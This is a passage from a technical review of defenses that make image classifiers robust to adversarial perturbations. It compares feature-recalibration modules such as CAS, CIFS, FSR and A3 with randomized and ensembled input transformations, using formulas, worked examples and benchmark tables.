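They also tested whether switching off the channels that count against the likely classes is enough. A mask that does roughly this and leaves the other channels unchanged raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.64% to 49.87%. The softmax mask, which also scales the useful channels by relevance, reached 51.23%. Accuracy on cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3%, but most of the difference between the classes remained.

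### Repairing activations instead of removing them

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) object in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that suppression also throws away useful information, because an activation that pushes the network toward the wrong class may still contain evidence for the right one. Their module, FSR, separates the activations and then corrects the less reliable part.

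A small convolutional network, the Separation Net, gives every activation a robustness score r. The module turns the score into a mask m between 0 and 1. During training it adds random noise to the choice, using a method called Gumbel softmax, which approximates a yes-or-no decision while keeping a usable gradient. At test time Kim and colleagues fix the two noise terms at the same value. They then cancel, and the formula reduces to

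m = 1 / (1 + exp(−r/τ))

with τ = 0.1. A score of 0.22 gives a mask value of 0.90, and −0.22 gives 0.10. The mask splits the features f into two parts:

f⁺ = m · f and f⁻ = (1 − m) · f

A second small network, the Recalibration Net R, looks at the unreliable part and computes a correction:

f̃⁻ = f⁻ + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

The module passes on the sum of f⁺ and f̃⁻.

An auxiliary classifier h teaches the two networks what to do. The separation loss rewards h for predicting the true label y from f⁺ and the most likely wrong label y′ from f⁻. The recalibration loss rewards it for predicting the true label from the corrected part:

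L_sep = CE(h(f⁺), y) + CE(h(f⁻), y′)

L_rec = CE(h(f̃⁻), y)

After training, FSR doesn't need h, because the mask and the correction depend only on the features. It doesn't guess a class at test time, so it avoids the specific failure of CAS. The Separation Net can still be wrong, and an attacker could try to raise the robustness scores of misleading activations. The main paper doesn't report an attack aimed at those scores.

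Take the strongly attacked cat again, with activations (2, 2, 4, 0). Suppose the mask is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), so the module trusts the first two channels. The two parts are then

f⁺ = (1.8, 1.8, 0.4, 0) and f⁻ = (0.2, 0.2, 3.6, 0)

Passing on only f⁺ would already correct the prediction, with scores of 2.7 for cat and 1.5 for dog. Suppose the Recalibration Net instead detects that the attack has erased the cat evidence in channel 4 and computes (0, 0, 0, 4). The mask scales this to (0, 0, 0, 3.6), so the output becomes (2, 2, 4, 3.6), with scores of 6.3 for cat and 5.6 for dog.

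The false signal in channel 3 is back at its full strength of 4. This isn't a quirk of the example. Since f⁺ and f⁻ add up to f, the output is always

f̃ = f + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

FSR therefore adds a correction to the original features, as a denoising block does, and removes nothing directly. Kim and colleagues also describe a Recalibration Net in which every block ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network can add missing evidence but not subtract false evidence. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which deals with data showing the same object in several views, replaces the unreliable part of the features with the corrected features instead of adding the two together.

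### Gains under PGD and AutoAttack

All three groups tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table lists each group's own plain network first, then the network with the module. "Last" is the network at the end of training, and "best" is the most robust version saved during training.

| Method | Clean pictures | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
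|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, last | 84.27% → 86.79% | 46.50% → 48.88% | 41.90% → 44.74% |
| CAS, best | 84.20% → 86.72% | 52.01% → 54.40% | 46.58% → 47.40% |
| CIFS, last | 84.56% → 83.86% | 46.62% → 51.23% | 44.00% → 46.20% |
| CIFS, best | 83.63% → 82.46% | 50.64% → 51.94% | not reported |
| FSR | 85.02% → 81.46% | 48.22% → 52.47% | 44.11% → 46.41% |

For CIFS, the AutoAttack figures come from only two of its four attacks and 2,000 pictures.

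The difference between "last" and "best" matters because long adversarial training overfits. The plain network of Yan and colleagues reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-20 after about 75 passes through the data, then fell to 46.62%. CIFS mostly prevented this fall, so its gain is 4.6 points when both networks train to the end but only 1.3 when the best version of each is compared. Stopping early would therefore have given most of the benefit without a module. On a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, the best plain version did better than the best one with CIFS, at 54.17% against 52.03% under 100 PGD steps. The AutoAttack gain from CAS likewise falls from 2.8 points to 0.8 when the best versions are compared.

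CIFS doesn't combine well with every training method either. With TRADES, it lowered accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 48.83% to 43.65%.

The results of Kim and colleagues are more consistent. FSR improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points with TRADES and 2.3 points with MART, a training method that gives extra weight to misclassified pictures. The improvement of "up to 8.57%" in their abstract comes from a VGG16 network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, under PGD-20. The gain on that network was 4.8 points when a picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four of their white-box attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was between 0.5 and 1.0 points for a ResNet-18, according to the tables in Kim, Cho and colleagues' (2023) *Supplementary Materials*. FSR also lowered accuracy on clean pictures there by as much as 4.6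 points, with TRADES.

Kim and colleagues also retested the two older methods. Under AutoAttack, CAS scored 44.23% and CIFS 43.94%, almost the same as the plain network's 44.11%. Lao and colleagues reused these figures to compare the methods with their own translation averaging.

### What the module contributes

For CAS, Bai and colleagues trained a network with the auxiliary classifier but without the multipliers. It reached 44.20% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.50% for the plain network and 48.88% for full CAS. The gain under that attack therefore depends on suppressing channels rather than on extra supervision in the middle of the network. Placing the module after the second of the network's four stages lowered accuracy on clean images to 71.89%, presumably because features that early don't identify the class well enough to choose multipliers.

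Kim and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation on FSR. In one, they kept the trained network and changed which features it passed on. In the other, they removed part of the module and retrained.

| Version of FSR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 44.11% |
| Full FSR | 46.41% |
| Same weights, only the robust part f⁺ | 45.82% |
| Same weights, only the non-robust part f⁻ | 28.39% |
| Same weights, only the corrected part f̃⁻ | 44.52% |
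| Retrained without recalibration | 44.96% |
| Retrained without separation | 45.47% |

The non-robust part alone gives the correct answer on 28.39% of adversarial pictures, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. This supports the claim that suppression discards useful evidence. The corrected part reaches 44.52%, so the Recalibration Net does recover class information. However, adding the corrected part to the robust part improves accuracy by only 0.6 points, so much of that information is already in the robust part.

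The version without separation is the closest thing FSR has to a control for extra capacity, though it is less clean than Xie and colleagues' null block. It runs the whole feature map through the Recalibration Net without trying to find unreliable activations, and still gets 1.4 of the 2.3 points. More than half of FSR's gain could therefore come from extra layers and an extra loss.

### Cost, and why the modules need training

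CAS is the smallest module, with an auxiliary classifier that needs 5,120 weights for 512 channels and ten classes. CIFS uses a similar classifier at the last stage and a slightly larger one at the stage before it. It increased the time for one round of adversarial training from 166 to 172 seconds. FSR adds 1.26 million weights to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18 and increased training time from 114 to 120 seconds per round. All three modules add little computation at test time because the network still processes each picture once.

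None of these modules can be added to a trained network without further training. Their weights must be learned from labeled examples, and the later layers must adjust to features with a different scale. For example, the multipliers in the CIFS mask add up to 1, so in a layer with 512 channels they average about 0.002. A network that had never trained with the mask would receive features hundreds of times weaker than usual. The auxiliary losses also change the weights of the earlier layers, so part of the benefit may come from those layers rather than the module.

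### Retests and newer modules

Later methods apply the correction to different parts of the features. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) scales each activation separately, whereas CAS and CIFS use one factor for a whole channel. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) separates the features by frequency. It uses a three-layer convolutional network to correct the high frequencies, which attacks tend to target, and then adds the low frequencies back. The aim is to keep useful fine detail that a low-pass filter would remove.

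*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest retest of these methods under AutoAttack. It covers 18 settings, combining two networks, three training methods and three image datasets. Besides CAS, CIFS and FSR, it includes two newer modules. EMFF (2025) estimates how uncertain the features are at several layers and uses these estimates to refine them. FTA2C (2026) extends FSR by aligning the features of clean and adversarial images. The paper also introduces its own module, A3.

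| Module | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Settings with a gain over the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.28% | |
| CAS | 43.40% | 0 of 18 |
| CIFS | 43.65% | 0 of 18 |
| FSR | 45.92% | 14 of 18 |
| FTA2C | 45.42% | 11 of 18 |
| EMFF | 45.84% | 17 of 18 |
| A3 | 47.28% | 18 of 18 |

In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, CAS and CIFS lowered accuracy in every setting, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The tests used the original code and recommended settings, but Gonçalves and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Kim and colleagues had also found no real gain from either method, so it is doubtful that suppressing channels helps under a strong attack. FSR does better, though its gains are mostly below one point and smaller than in the original paper. FTA2C adds 10.71 million weights to a ResNet-18, almost doubling its size, and is less consistent than the method it extends.

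A3 needs only 0.27 million extra weights. It predicts a mask that marks some of the channels, and then compares the activation in those channels, s₂, with the activation in all channels, s₁:

q = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

The module multiplies the marked channels by 1 − q and the others by q. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, q is 0.67, so the marked channels keep 33% of their activation and the others keep 67%. During training, A3 also computes an amplified version, with factors of 1 + q and 2 − q respectively. One loss penalizes the network when the weakened features of an adversarial image give a larger error than the amplified features. Like FSR, A3 doesn't need a predicted class at test time.

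A3 raises accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.12% to 58.66%, but under AutoAttack the gain is 3.0 points, less than a third as large. Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the module off after training and tested the same weights:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

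Switching the module on at test time adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so its scaling mainly makes PGD less effective. Most of the improvement that remains under AutoAttack comes from the network's trained weights, which suggests that A3 works better as a training method than as a filter.

Gonçalves and colleagues write that A3 has the highest AutoAttack accuracy under all three training methods. However, their tables show EMFF scoring higher in two cases, when a WideResNet-34-10 is trained on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) with TRADES and with MART. AutoAttack doesn't target any particular module, unlike the attacks that Yan and colleagues ran on CAS, so an attack aimed at the newer modules' masks could still lower their accuracy.

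## How randomized and ensembled transformations work

Most transformation defenses work with an already trained network, unlike CAS, CIFS and FSR. Random resizing and padding and the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) apply new random transformations each time the model runs. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) and latent translation averaging apply a fixed set of transformations and average the results.

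### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ImageNet classifiers. (The first author, Cihang Xie, later led the work on denoising blocks.) For a picture of 299×299 pixels, the defense works like this:

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the picture to r×r pixels.
2. Place it at a random position in a frame of 331×331 pixels and fill the rest with zeros.
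3. Classify the result.

An r × r image fits into the 331 × 331 frame in (331 − r + 1)² positions, and summing over all sizes gives 12,528 patterns. The classifier needs no retraining. With the defense, Inception v3 correctly classified 97.3% of the clean images in a test set it had classified perfectly without the defense.

Xie and colleagues had the attacker either ignore the defense, target the network under one fixed pattern, or target it under 21 patterns at once. The defense then drew its own pattern at random.

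| Attack on Inception v3 | No defense | Defense ignored | One pattern targeted | 21 patterns targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget of 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner (C&W) | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The very high figures come from attacks that look for small changes. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and C&W also penalizes the size of the change. Their adversarial images therefore tend to lie just past the boundary, where a slight disturbance can move them back across it. FGSM, which always uses its whole perturbation budget, is much weaker against the undefended network, but its images more often remain adversarial after resizing. Xie and colleagues give a related explanation, that iterative attacks overfit to the network they target.

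They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a fresh sample of them at each step. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the original tests included no adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the transformations.

Another of the original experiments removed the randomness. The defense padded a 330×330 picture by one pixel in each dimension, so the picture could sit in any of the frame's four corners. The attacker fitted the perturbation to three corners, and the defense always used the fourth. Under the C&W attack, Inception v3's accuracy was 0.8% at the three corners and 70.2% at the fourth. Under DeepFool, its accuracy at the fourth corner was 97.2%. This defense uses no randomness or averaging, so the protection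 must come from disrupting a perturbation that was fitted too precisely. An attacker who fitted the perturbation to the fourth corner would presumably succeed there too.

Changing the colors disrupts the perturbation much less than moving the pixels does. When the attacker ignored the defense, a random change in brightness gave Inception v3 34.5% accuracy against C&W, compared with 96.9% for resizing and padding.

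The more elaborate version that came second in the 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* used an adversarially trained network, averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns and flipped the image half the time. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the same kind of adversarially trained network alone.

### A barrage of random transforms

If a defense has only a few transformations, an attacker can find a perturbation that works for all of them. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to prevent this by combining many transformations that are weak individually. BaRT has 25 of them in ten groups. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the groups include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, color changes and denoising. For each picture, BaRT does the following:

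1. Draw k different transformations from the set.
2. Draw a strength for each, such as the quality setting for JPEG compression.
3. Apply them one after another in random order.
4. Classify the result.

Sitawarin and colleagues write the general form of such a defense as an average over n independent draws:

g(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ σ(f(t(x; θᵢ)))

Here θᵢ specifies the types, order and strengths of the transformations in draw i, t is the resulting chain, and σ turns the network's scores into probabilities. They found that averaging the probabilities worked better than BaRT's own rule, a majority vote over the predicted classes.

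The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of ordered selections of k transformations out of n as n!/(n − k)!. If BaRT could combine its 25 transformations freely, it would have about 6.4 million sequences for k = 5 and 12 trillion for k = 10, not counting the random strengths. But EOT estimates an average from a sample, so a large set of sequences helps the defense only if their gradients differ so much that a sample of practical size gives a poor estimate.

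The original attack on BaRT was adaptive. It combined PGD with EOT and with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), for which Raff and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the transformations. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article on the work by its own researchers, gives these results on ImageNet:

| Network | Clean pictures | Under attack |
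|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 36% |

Raff and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 24 times over previous work, which matches the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the earlier network, which also had a different architecture, had almost no robustness. BaRT lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 11 points, far more than resizing and padding did. Sitawarin and colleagues later found that the imitation networks had made the attack much too weak, so the 36% is best read as what was claimed at the time.

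### Averaging class scores over fixed copies

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, chose transformations that would make their defense easy to attack properly. TTE runs the network on the original picture and on a fixed list of changed copies, then averages the class scores:

s(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ f(tₖ(x))

The copies are a mirror image, a few crops and the mirror images of those crops. To crop a CIFAR-10 picture, TTE adds four pixels of padding on every side and cuts out a window of the original size. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows, each equivalent to shifting the picture by up to four pixels. TTE picks the windows at random during setup and then keeps them. Flipping and cropping only move pixels, so gradients pass through them exactly. Because the windows are also fixed, the attacker needs neither BPDA nor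 EOT.

For example, suppose an attack changes the original picture's scores to 0.4 for cat and 0.6 for dog, while the mirror image still gets 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so TTE classifies the picture as a cat. An attacker who knows about the mirror image has to find a single perturbation that lowers cat's average score.

Pérez and colleagues ran AutoAttack against the whole averaged model. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, TTE raised the accuracy under attack of seven published defenses by 1.3 to 2.7 points, 2.04 on average. On ImageNet at 16/255, it raised the accuracy of the published network with denoising blocks from 4.23% to 6.44%. They found no sign of gradient masking, since more attack steps barely changed the results and the accuracy of a network with TTE fell to 0.01% at 64/255.

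Most of the gain came from the mirror image. On a network trained with TRADES, the mirror image alone added 1.70 points, three crops added 0.52, and the best combination of flips and crops added 2.38.

Using Gaussian blur as the added transformation lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 points, even though blur removes the high frequencies in which many perturbations lie. This was apparently because the network had never trained on blurred images. Crops lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 to 7.3 points in a network trained without random crops. Averaging therefore seems to help only when the network already handles the transformed copies well.

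### Averaging aligned feature maps

Latent translation averaging combines the copies inside the network. Lao and colleagues write φ for the part of the network up to some layer, g for a shift of the picture, and A_g for the operation that moves the resulting feature map back into place. The layer's output becomes

φ̂(x) = (1/N) · Σ A_g(φ(g(x)))

where the sum runs over all N = (2d + 1)² whole-pixel shifts of at most d pixels along each axis. The rest of the network runs once, on the averaged map.

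Moving a feature map back by one pixel takes some care because one feature usually represents a patch of many pixels. In a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, the method copies each patch's features to all of its pixels and shifts the enlarged map back, so each pixel carries the features of the patch it landed in. The method then averages the enlarged maps and averages over each patch to return to the original size.

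For example, suppose a network divides a 6×6-pixel image into nine patches of 2×2 pixels and describes each patch with one number. The pixel in the third row and third column is at the top left of the middle patch. With d = 1 there are nine copies of the image. The pixel stays in the middle patch in four of them, moves to the patch above in two, to the patch on the left in two, and to the patch above and to the left in one.

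Suppose that the clean picture gives a feature of 1 in every copy. The network also weights the four pixels of a patch by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, and the attacker adds +0.5 and −0.5 across the picture in the same pattern. Without a shift, the attack adds 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the feature becomes 3. A shift by one pixel along one axis puts every +0.5 under a weight of −1, so the feature becomes 1 − 2 = −1. A diagonal shift lines the patterns up again. The pixel receives these values:

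| | Left | No sideways shift | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| **No vertical shift** | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Down** | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The average over the nine copies is (5 × 3 − 4 × 1)/9 ≈ 1.22, so averaging reduces the error from 2 to 0.22. This is a favorable case. If the attacker found a perturbation that added 2 in all nine copies, the average would stay at 3.

The published version uses every shift in the range, so the same image always gives the same output and an attacker has no random choice to guess. Lao and colleagues treat TTE as a special case of their method that averages at the network's output. Class scores have no spatial position, so TTE doesn't need to align them before averaging.

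### Why this isn't the same as blurring

Blurring averages the shifted pictures and then runs the network once. In the earlier example of a 3×3 patch with a spike of 10.0 in the center, a mean filter replaced the spike with 2.0. If a layer copies the picture into its feature map, the spike is in a different position in each of the nine shifted copies, but alignment moves it back to the center, so the average there is still 10.0. Without alignment, averaging would spread the spike over nine positions, as blurring does.

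The same holds for any layer whose feature map shifts by the same amount as the input image. Away from the edges, A_g(φ(g(x))) then equals φ(x) for every shift. The method can remove only what differs between the aligned copies, so averaging them leaves both the fine detail and the attack unchanged.

Real networks respond differently to shifted copies of a picture because they compute many features on a grid coarser than the pixels. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes which pixels end up in the same patch. The method relies on this regrouping disrupting a perturbation fitted to one grouping more than it disrupts the picture's content. Lao and colleagues argue that their method avoids the information loss of smoothing. It does lose less information than blurring, but the final averaging over each patch still mixes in some features from neighboring patches.

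### Layers, rotations and clean pictures

A ResNet-50 on ImageNet served for the main design studies. In one, Lao and colleagues changed the layer at which they averaged and attacked with PGD:

| Where the averaging happens | 8/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 8.51% | 15.21% |
| After the initial convolution | 16.91% | 19.59% |
| After the first residual block | 22.44% | 27.57% |
| After the second residual block | 24.88% | 30.11% |
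| After the third residual block | 21.76% | 27.18% |

The second block was best at every budget, even though its features aligned least well. Lao and colleagues measured the correlation between the original features and the realigned features of a shifted picture as 0.75 after the first block, 0.59 after the second, 0.68 after the third and 0.88 after the fourth. These measurements don't fit their suggested explanation that deeper features follow the picture's shifts less closely and therefore align less well. The second block may have done best because averaging has more to remove where the copies disagree, but four correlations aren't enough to establish this.

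They also replaced the shifts with small rotations. At 8/255, rotations gave slightly higher accuracy than shifts at the lowest level, d = 1 (20.01% against 18.40%), but much lower accuracy at d = 3 (15.15% against 21.17%). Accuracy kept improving with more shifts but fell at higher levels of rotation. Rotated pixels usually fall between the points of the grid, so the program has to interpolate, which blurs the picture a little. Rotated features also aligned less well than shifted ones in all four blocks. The method can therefore work with transformations other than shifts, but shifts suit a convolutional network better.

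The method used to fill the empty edge of a shifted image matters less. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, five alternatives to filling with zeros gave accuracies between 54.29% and 55.24% under 100 steps of PGD.

Averaging didn't lower accuracy on clean images. With d = 3, accuracy rose from 93.26% to 93.64% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and from 74.90% to 75.16% for a small vision transformer on ImageNet. These gains are too small to mean much. In another ImageNet test from the same paper, the undefended small transformer had a clean accuracy of 72.9%, so the difference between test setups is several times larger than its gain from averaging. There is no matching clean figure for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the network used in the layer and rotation studies.

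### An undefended network with 8.51% accuracy

A normally trained network should have almost no accuracy left at an attack budget of 8/255. Pérez and colleagues write that the usual budgets reduce undefended models to about 0%, and they had to lower theirs to 2/255 to see any differences. The undefended ResNet-50 in the BaRT experiments scored 0.0%. In Lao and colleagues' own tests, an undefended MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.03% under PGD at 8/255, but their ResNet-50 kept 8.51%.

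The results at other budgets look odd too. The undefended ResNet-50 scored 15.21% at 1/255, 11.10% at 2/255, 9.45% at 4/255 and 8.51% at 8/255. An eightfold increase in the budget lowered its score by less than seven points, which suggests that the attack used the larger budget poorly. It may have taken too few steps, used an unsuitable step size or stalled on pictures where the network was very confident, the problem that Croce and Hein found with PGD's usual loss.

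The 16-point gain from averaging after the second block was therefore measured against a fairly weak attack. The attacker probably also ignored the averaging, because Lao and colleagues describe the attack in these studies simply as PGD and present their adaptive attack as a separate setting. A stronger attack could lower both figures and change which layer comes out best.

### Disruption, averaging and hidden draws

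Sitawarin and colleagues list explanations that researchers have offered for why random defenses might work. Randomness may smooth away the winding parts of the decision boundary where adversarial examples often lie, act like an ensemble of models, or give the attacker a moving target. To compare these four designs, it is more useful to ask what an attacker would have to know to remove the benefit of each.

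| Design | Disrupts a fitted perturbation | Averages | Hides the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | yes | only in the contest version | yes |
| BaRT | yes | by majority vote | yes |
| TTE | yes | class scores | no |
| Latent translation averaging | yes | aligned feature maps | no |

Disruption protects against an attacker who fitted the perturbation to a different version of the image. This protection can be large, as the one-pixel padding test showed, but it is also the easiest benefit to remove, because an attacker who knows the transformation can compute gradients through it.

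Hiding the draw keeps that knowledge from the attacker. This works only if a perturbation that fools the network under some draws fails under others. In tests by Xie and colleagues, preparing the attack for 21 of the 12,528 patterns reduced Inception v3's accuracy under C&W from about 97% to 63%.

Averaging changes the function that the attacker has to fool, so some of its benefit can remain even when the attacker knows everything. TTE gives the cleanest measurement of this benefit, because it has no randomness to hide from the attacker and AutoAttack targeted the exact set of transformed copies. Adversarially trained networks gained about two percentage points. A normally trained ResNet-18 gained more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 16.18% to 29.81%, but the same kind of network gained only one point on CIFAR-100. If the attacker ignored the shifts in the ResNet-50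 studies of latent translation averaging, their results can't show how much of the benefit came from averaging and how much from disrupting the attack.

Averaging a random defense's predictions over more draws per image makes the result more stable but also more predictable to an attacker, because the average gets closer to the expected output over all draws. That expected output is a fixed function, and it is what EOT targets. The contest version of random resizing and padding made this tradeoff by averaging over 30 draws.

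## Comparisons on the same network

Feature-level and transformation defenses are easiest to compare when they protect the same network. Lao and colleagues compare them on CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They test the network alone, with four feature-level methods, with test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) and with latent translation averaging, always at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They use the code and attack settings of Kim and colleagues, whose results for Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) reappear in the table.

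| Defense added to the network | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02% | 46.37% | 47.38% | 45.90% | 44.11% |
| Denoising blocks | 85.14% | 46.70% | 47.72% | 45.82% | 44.57% |
| CAS | 85.78% | 49.91% | 53.47% | 46.46% | 44.23% |
| CIFS | 79.87% | 48.17% | 49.89% | 47.26% | 43.94% |
| FSR | 81.46% | 51.02% | 49.44% | 48.34% | 46.41% |
| TTE | 85.25% | 51.65% | 52.45% | 50.60% | not reported |
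| Latent translation averaging | 84.93% | 55.17% | 55.53% | 53.68% | 49.78% |
| The same, attacker uses every shift | 84.93% | 52.39% | 52.73% | 50.95% | not reported |

C&W here is a 30-step version of PGD that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss and stays within the budget. It differs from the C&W attack used against random resizing and padding, which was designed to keep the change small as well as cause a misclassification. The Ensemble column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under each of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

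Against an attacker who ignores the shifts, averaging has the highest accuracy under every attack. Under AutoAttack, it beats FSR by 3.4 points, while denoising blocks, CAS and CIFS are all within half a point of the plain network. A later feature module, A3, reached 47.28% under AutoAttack on a similar ResNet-18 in tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, about a point more than FSR has here.

Averaging also leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, whereas FSR lowers it by 3.6 points and CIFS by 5.2, and this advantage doesn't depend on the attack.

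### An attacker who uses every shift

For the last row, the attacker had the weights and computed gradients through every shifted copy. This lowered accuracy by 2.8 points under PGD-100 and by 2.7 on the Ensemble measure. Averaging still beat the plain network by 5.1 points on the Ensemble measure, about two thirds of the 7.8-point gain it gave when the attacker ignored the averaging.

Lao and colleagues write that their method is significantly more robust than the baselines even in this setting, but two results contradict this. CAS scores 53.47% under C&W, against 52.73% for averaging, and TTE scores 59.20% under single-step FGSM, against 58.81%. Averaging leads TTE by only 0.7 points under PGD-100 and by 0.35 points on the Ensemble measure, which is 35 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set.

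How much these differences mean depends on how Lao and colleagues attacked the other methods. Denoising filters and FSR's masks are part of the network and have usable gradients, so ordinary PGD on the whole network already takes them into account. Lao and colleagues describe the baselines as facing only non-adaptive attacks, which would make the lead in the last row more impressive, but this description is misleading for the feature-level methods.

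Kim and colleagues checked FSR for gradient masking. Its accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and reached 0% when the budget was unlimited, and white-box attacks lowered it more than black-box attacks did. They also tried a binary mask, which gives an attacker less useful gradients. FSR scored 44.26% under AutoAttack with this mask and 46.41% with the smooth one. An attack aimed at FSR's robustness scores might lower its accuracy further, but the existing attack is already close to the one in the last row of the table.

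The fairest comparison with FSR therefore uses that last row. Averaging leads by 1.4 points under PGD-100, 3.3 under C&W and 2.6 on the Ensemble measure. The Ensemble lead is about half of the 5.3 points seen against an attacker who ignores the shifts. Much of the remaining lead comes from FSR's lower clean accuracy. On the Ensemble measure, averaging keeps 60.0% of its clean accuracy and FSR 59.3%, compared with 54.0% for the plain network. The two methods add about the same resistance to attack, but averaging does so without lowering clean accuracy.

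### Why CAS does so well under C&W

The high C&W score of CAS is almost certainly an artifact of the attack. The PGD-20 tests by Yan and colleagues had already shown how much the accuracy of CAS depends on whether the attacker targets its modules. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) gives the matching results for C&W and PGD-100:

| Weight of the CAS modules in the attack | C&W | PGD-100 |
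|---|---|---|
| 0 (final output only) | 88.52% | 88.24% |
| 0.1 | 85.51% | 62.40% |
| 1 | 62.34% | 56.02% |
| 2 (as in training) | 54.94% | 50.62% |
| 10 | 49.35% | 47.70% |
| First module only | 44.18% | 43.22% |

The figures in the comparison by Lao and colleagues, 53.47% and 49.91%, are closest to those for a weight of 2. The attacker probably used the training weight in that comparison too, although the networks differ. Attacking only the first module would probably have removed the apparent advantage.

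In the comparison table, AutoAttack reduces CAS's accuracy to 44.23%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that, however high its accuracy under C&W. CAS's Ensemble score is also 3.5 points below its lowest score under any single attack, compared with only 0.5 points for the plain network. Different attacks fooled the CAS network on different pictures, which suggests that none of them worked well alone.

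### How much TTE gains

Lao and colleagues describe their attacks on the baselines as non-adaptive, which for TTE means that the attacker ignored its extra copies. TTE's gain of 4.7 points on the Ensemble measure is consistent with this, since Pérez and colleagues found smaller gains, of 1.3 to 2.7 points, when AutoAttack targeted all the copies. However, the two studies also used different attacks and networks.

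TTE should therefore be compared with averaging under an attacker who ignores the shifts. In that comparison, averaging leads by 3.1 points on the Ensemble measure. The 0.35-point lead in the last row comes from comparing a harder attack on averaging with an easier one on TTE.

The two methods are also more alike in this test than their descriptions suggest. Lao and colleagues average the features of the ResNet-18 after its last convolutional block. Only two operations follow. The network averages each channel over all positions, which is called pooling, and a linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns the result into class scores. Both operations can trade places with the averaging over copies:

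W · pool( (1/N) Σ A_g(φ(g(x))) ) + b = (1/N) Σ [ W · pool(A_g(φ(g(x)))) + b ]

The right-hand side is an average of class scores, as in TTE. The alignment A_g only moves features to other positions, and pooling does not depend on position, so alignment matters only for features that fall off the edge of the map.

For example, suppose a channel has the values 2, 4, 0 and 0 at four positions, and a shift turns them into 0, 2, 4 and 0. Average pooling gives 1.5 either way, so aligning the maps before pooling would not change the result.

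On this network, the two methods differ mostly in which copies of the image they use. Latent translation averaging uses every small shift, and TTE uses a mirror image and a few crops. The table gives almost no evidence that combining features is better than combining scores. Testing that would require averaging in an earlier layer, against an attacker who knows about the averaging.

### The missing AutoAttack result

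The last row of the table has no result for AutoAttack, the hardest test listed. The 49.78% for averaging comes from an attack that ignored the shifts, while FSR's 46.41% comes from an attack on a network that includes FSR.

The other ResNet-18 results give a rough estimate of the missing AutoAttack score. Their AutoAttack scores are 1.3 to 4.7 points lower than their Ensemble scores. Subtracting the same amounts from 50.95% gives 46.3% to 49.7%. Averaging would probably still beat FSR, but at the bottom of the range the two are level. The estimate assumes that AutoAttack would work about as well on the averaged network as on the others.

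Lao and colleagues also added averaging to networks trained with TRADES and MART, again without an AutoAttack result for an attacker who knows the shifts:

| Network | PGD-100 | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 55.16% → 57.87% | 53.38% → 56.28% | 46.81% → 54.02% |
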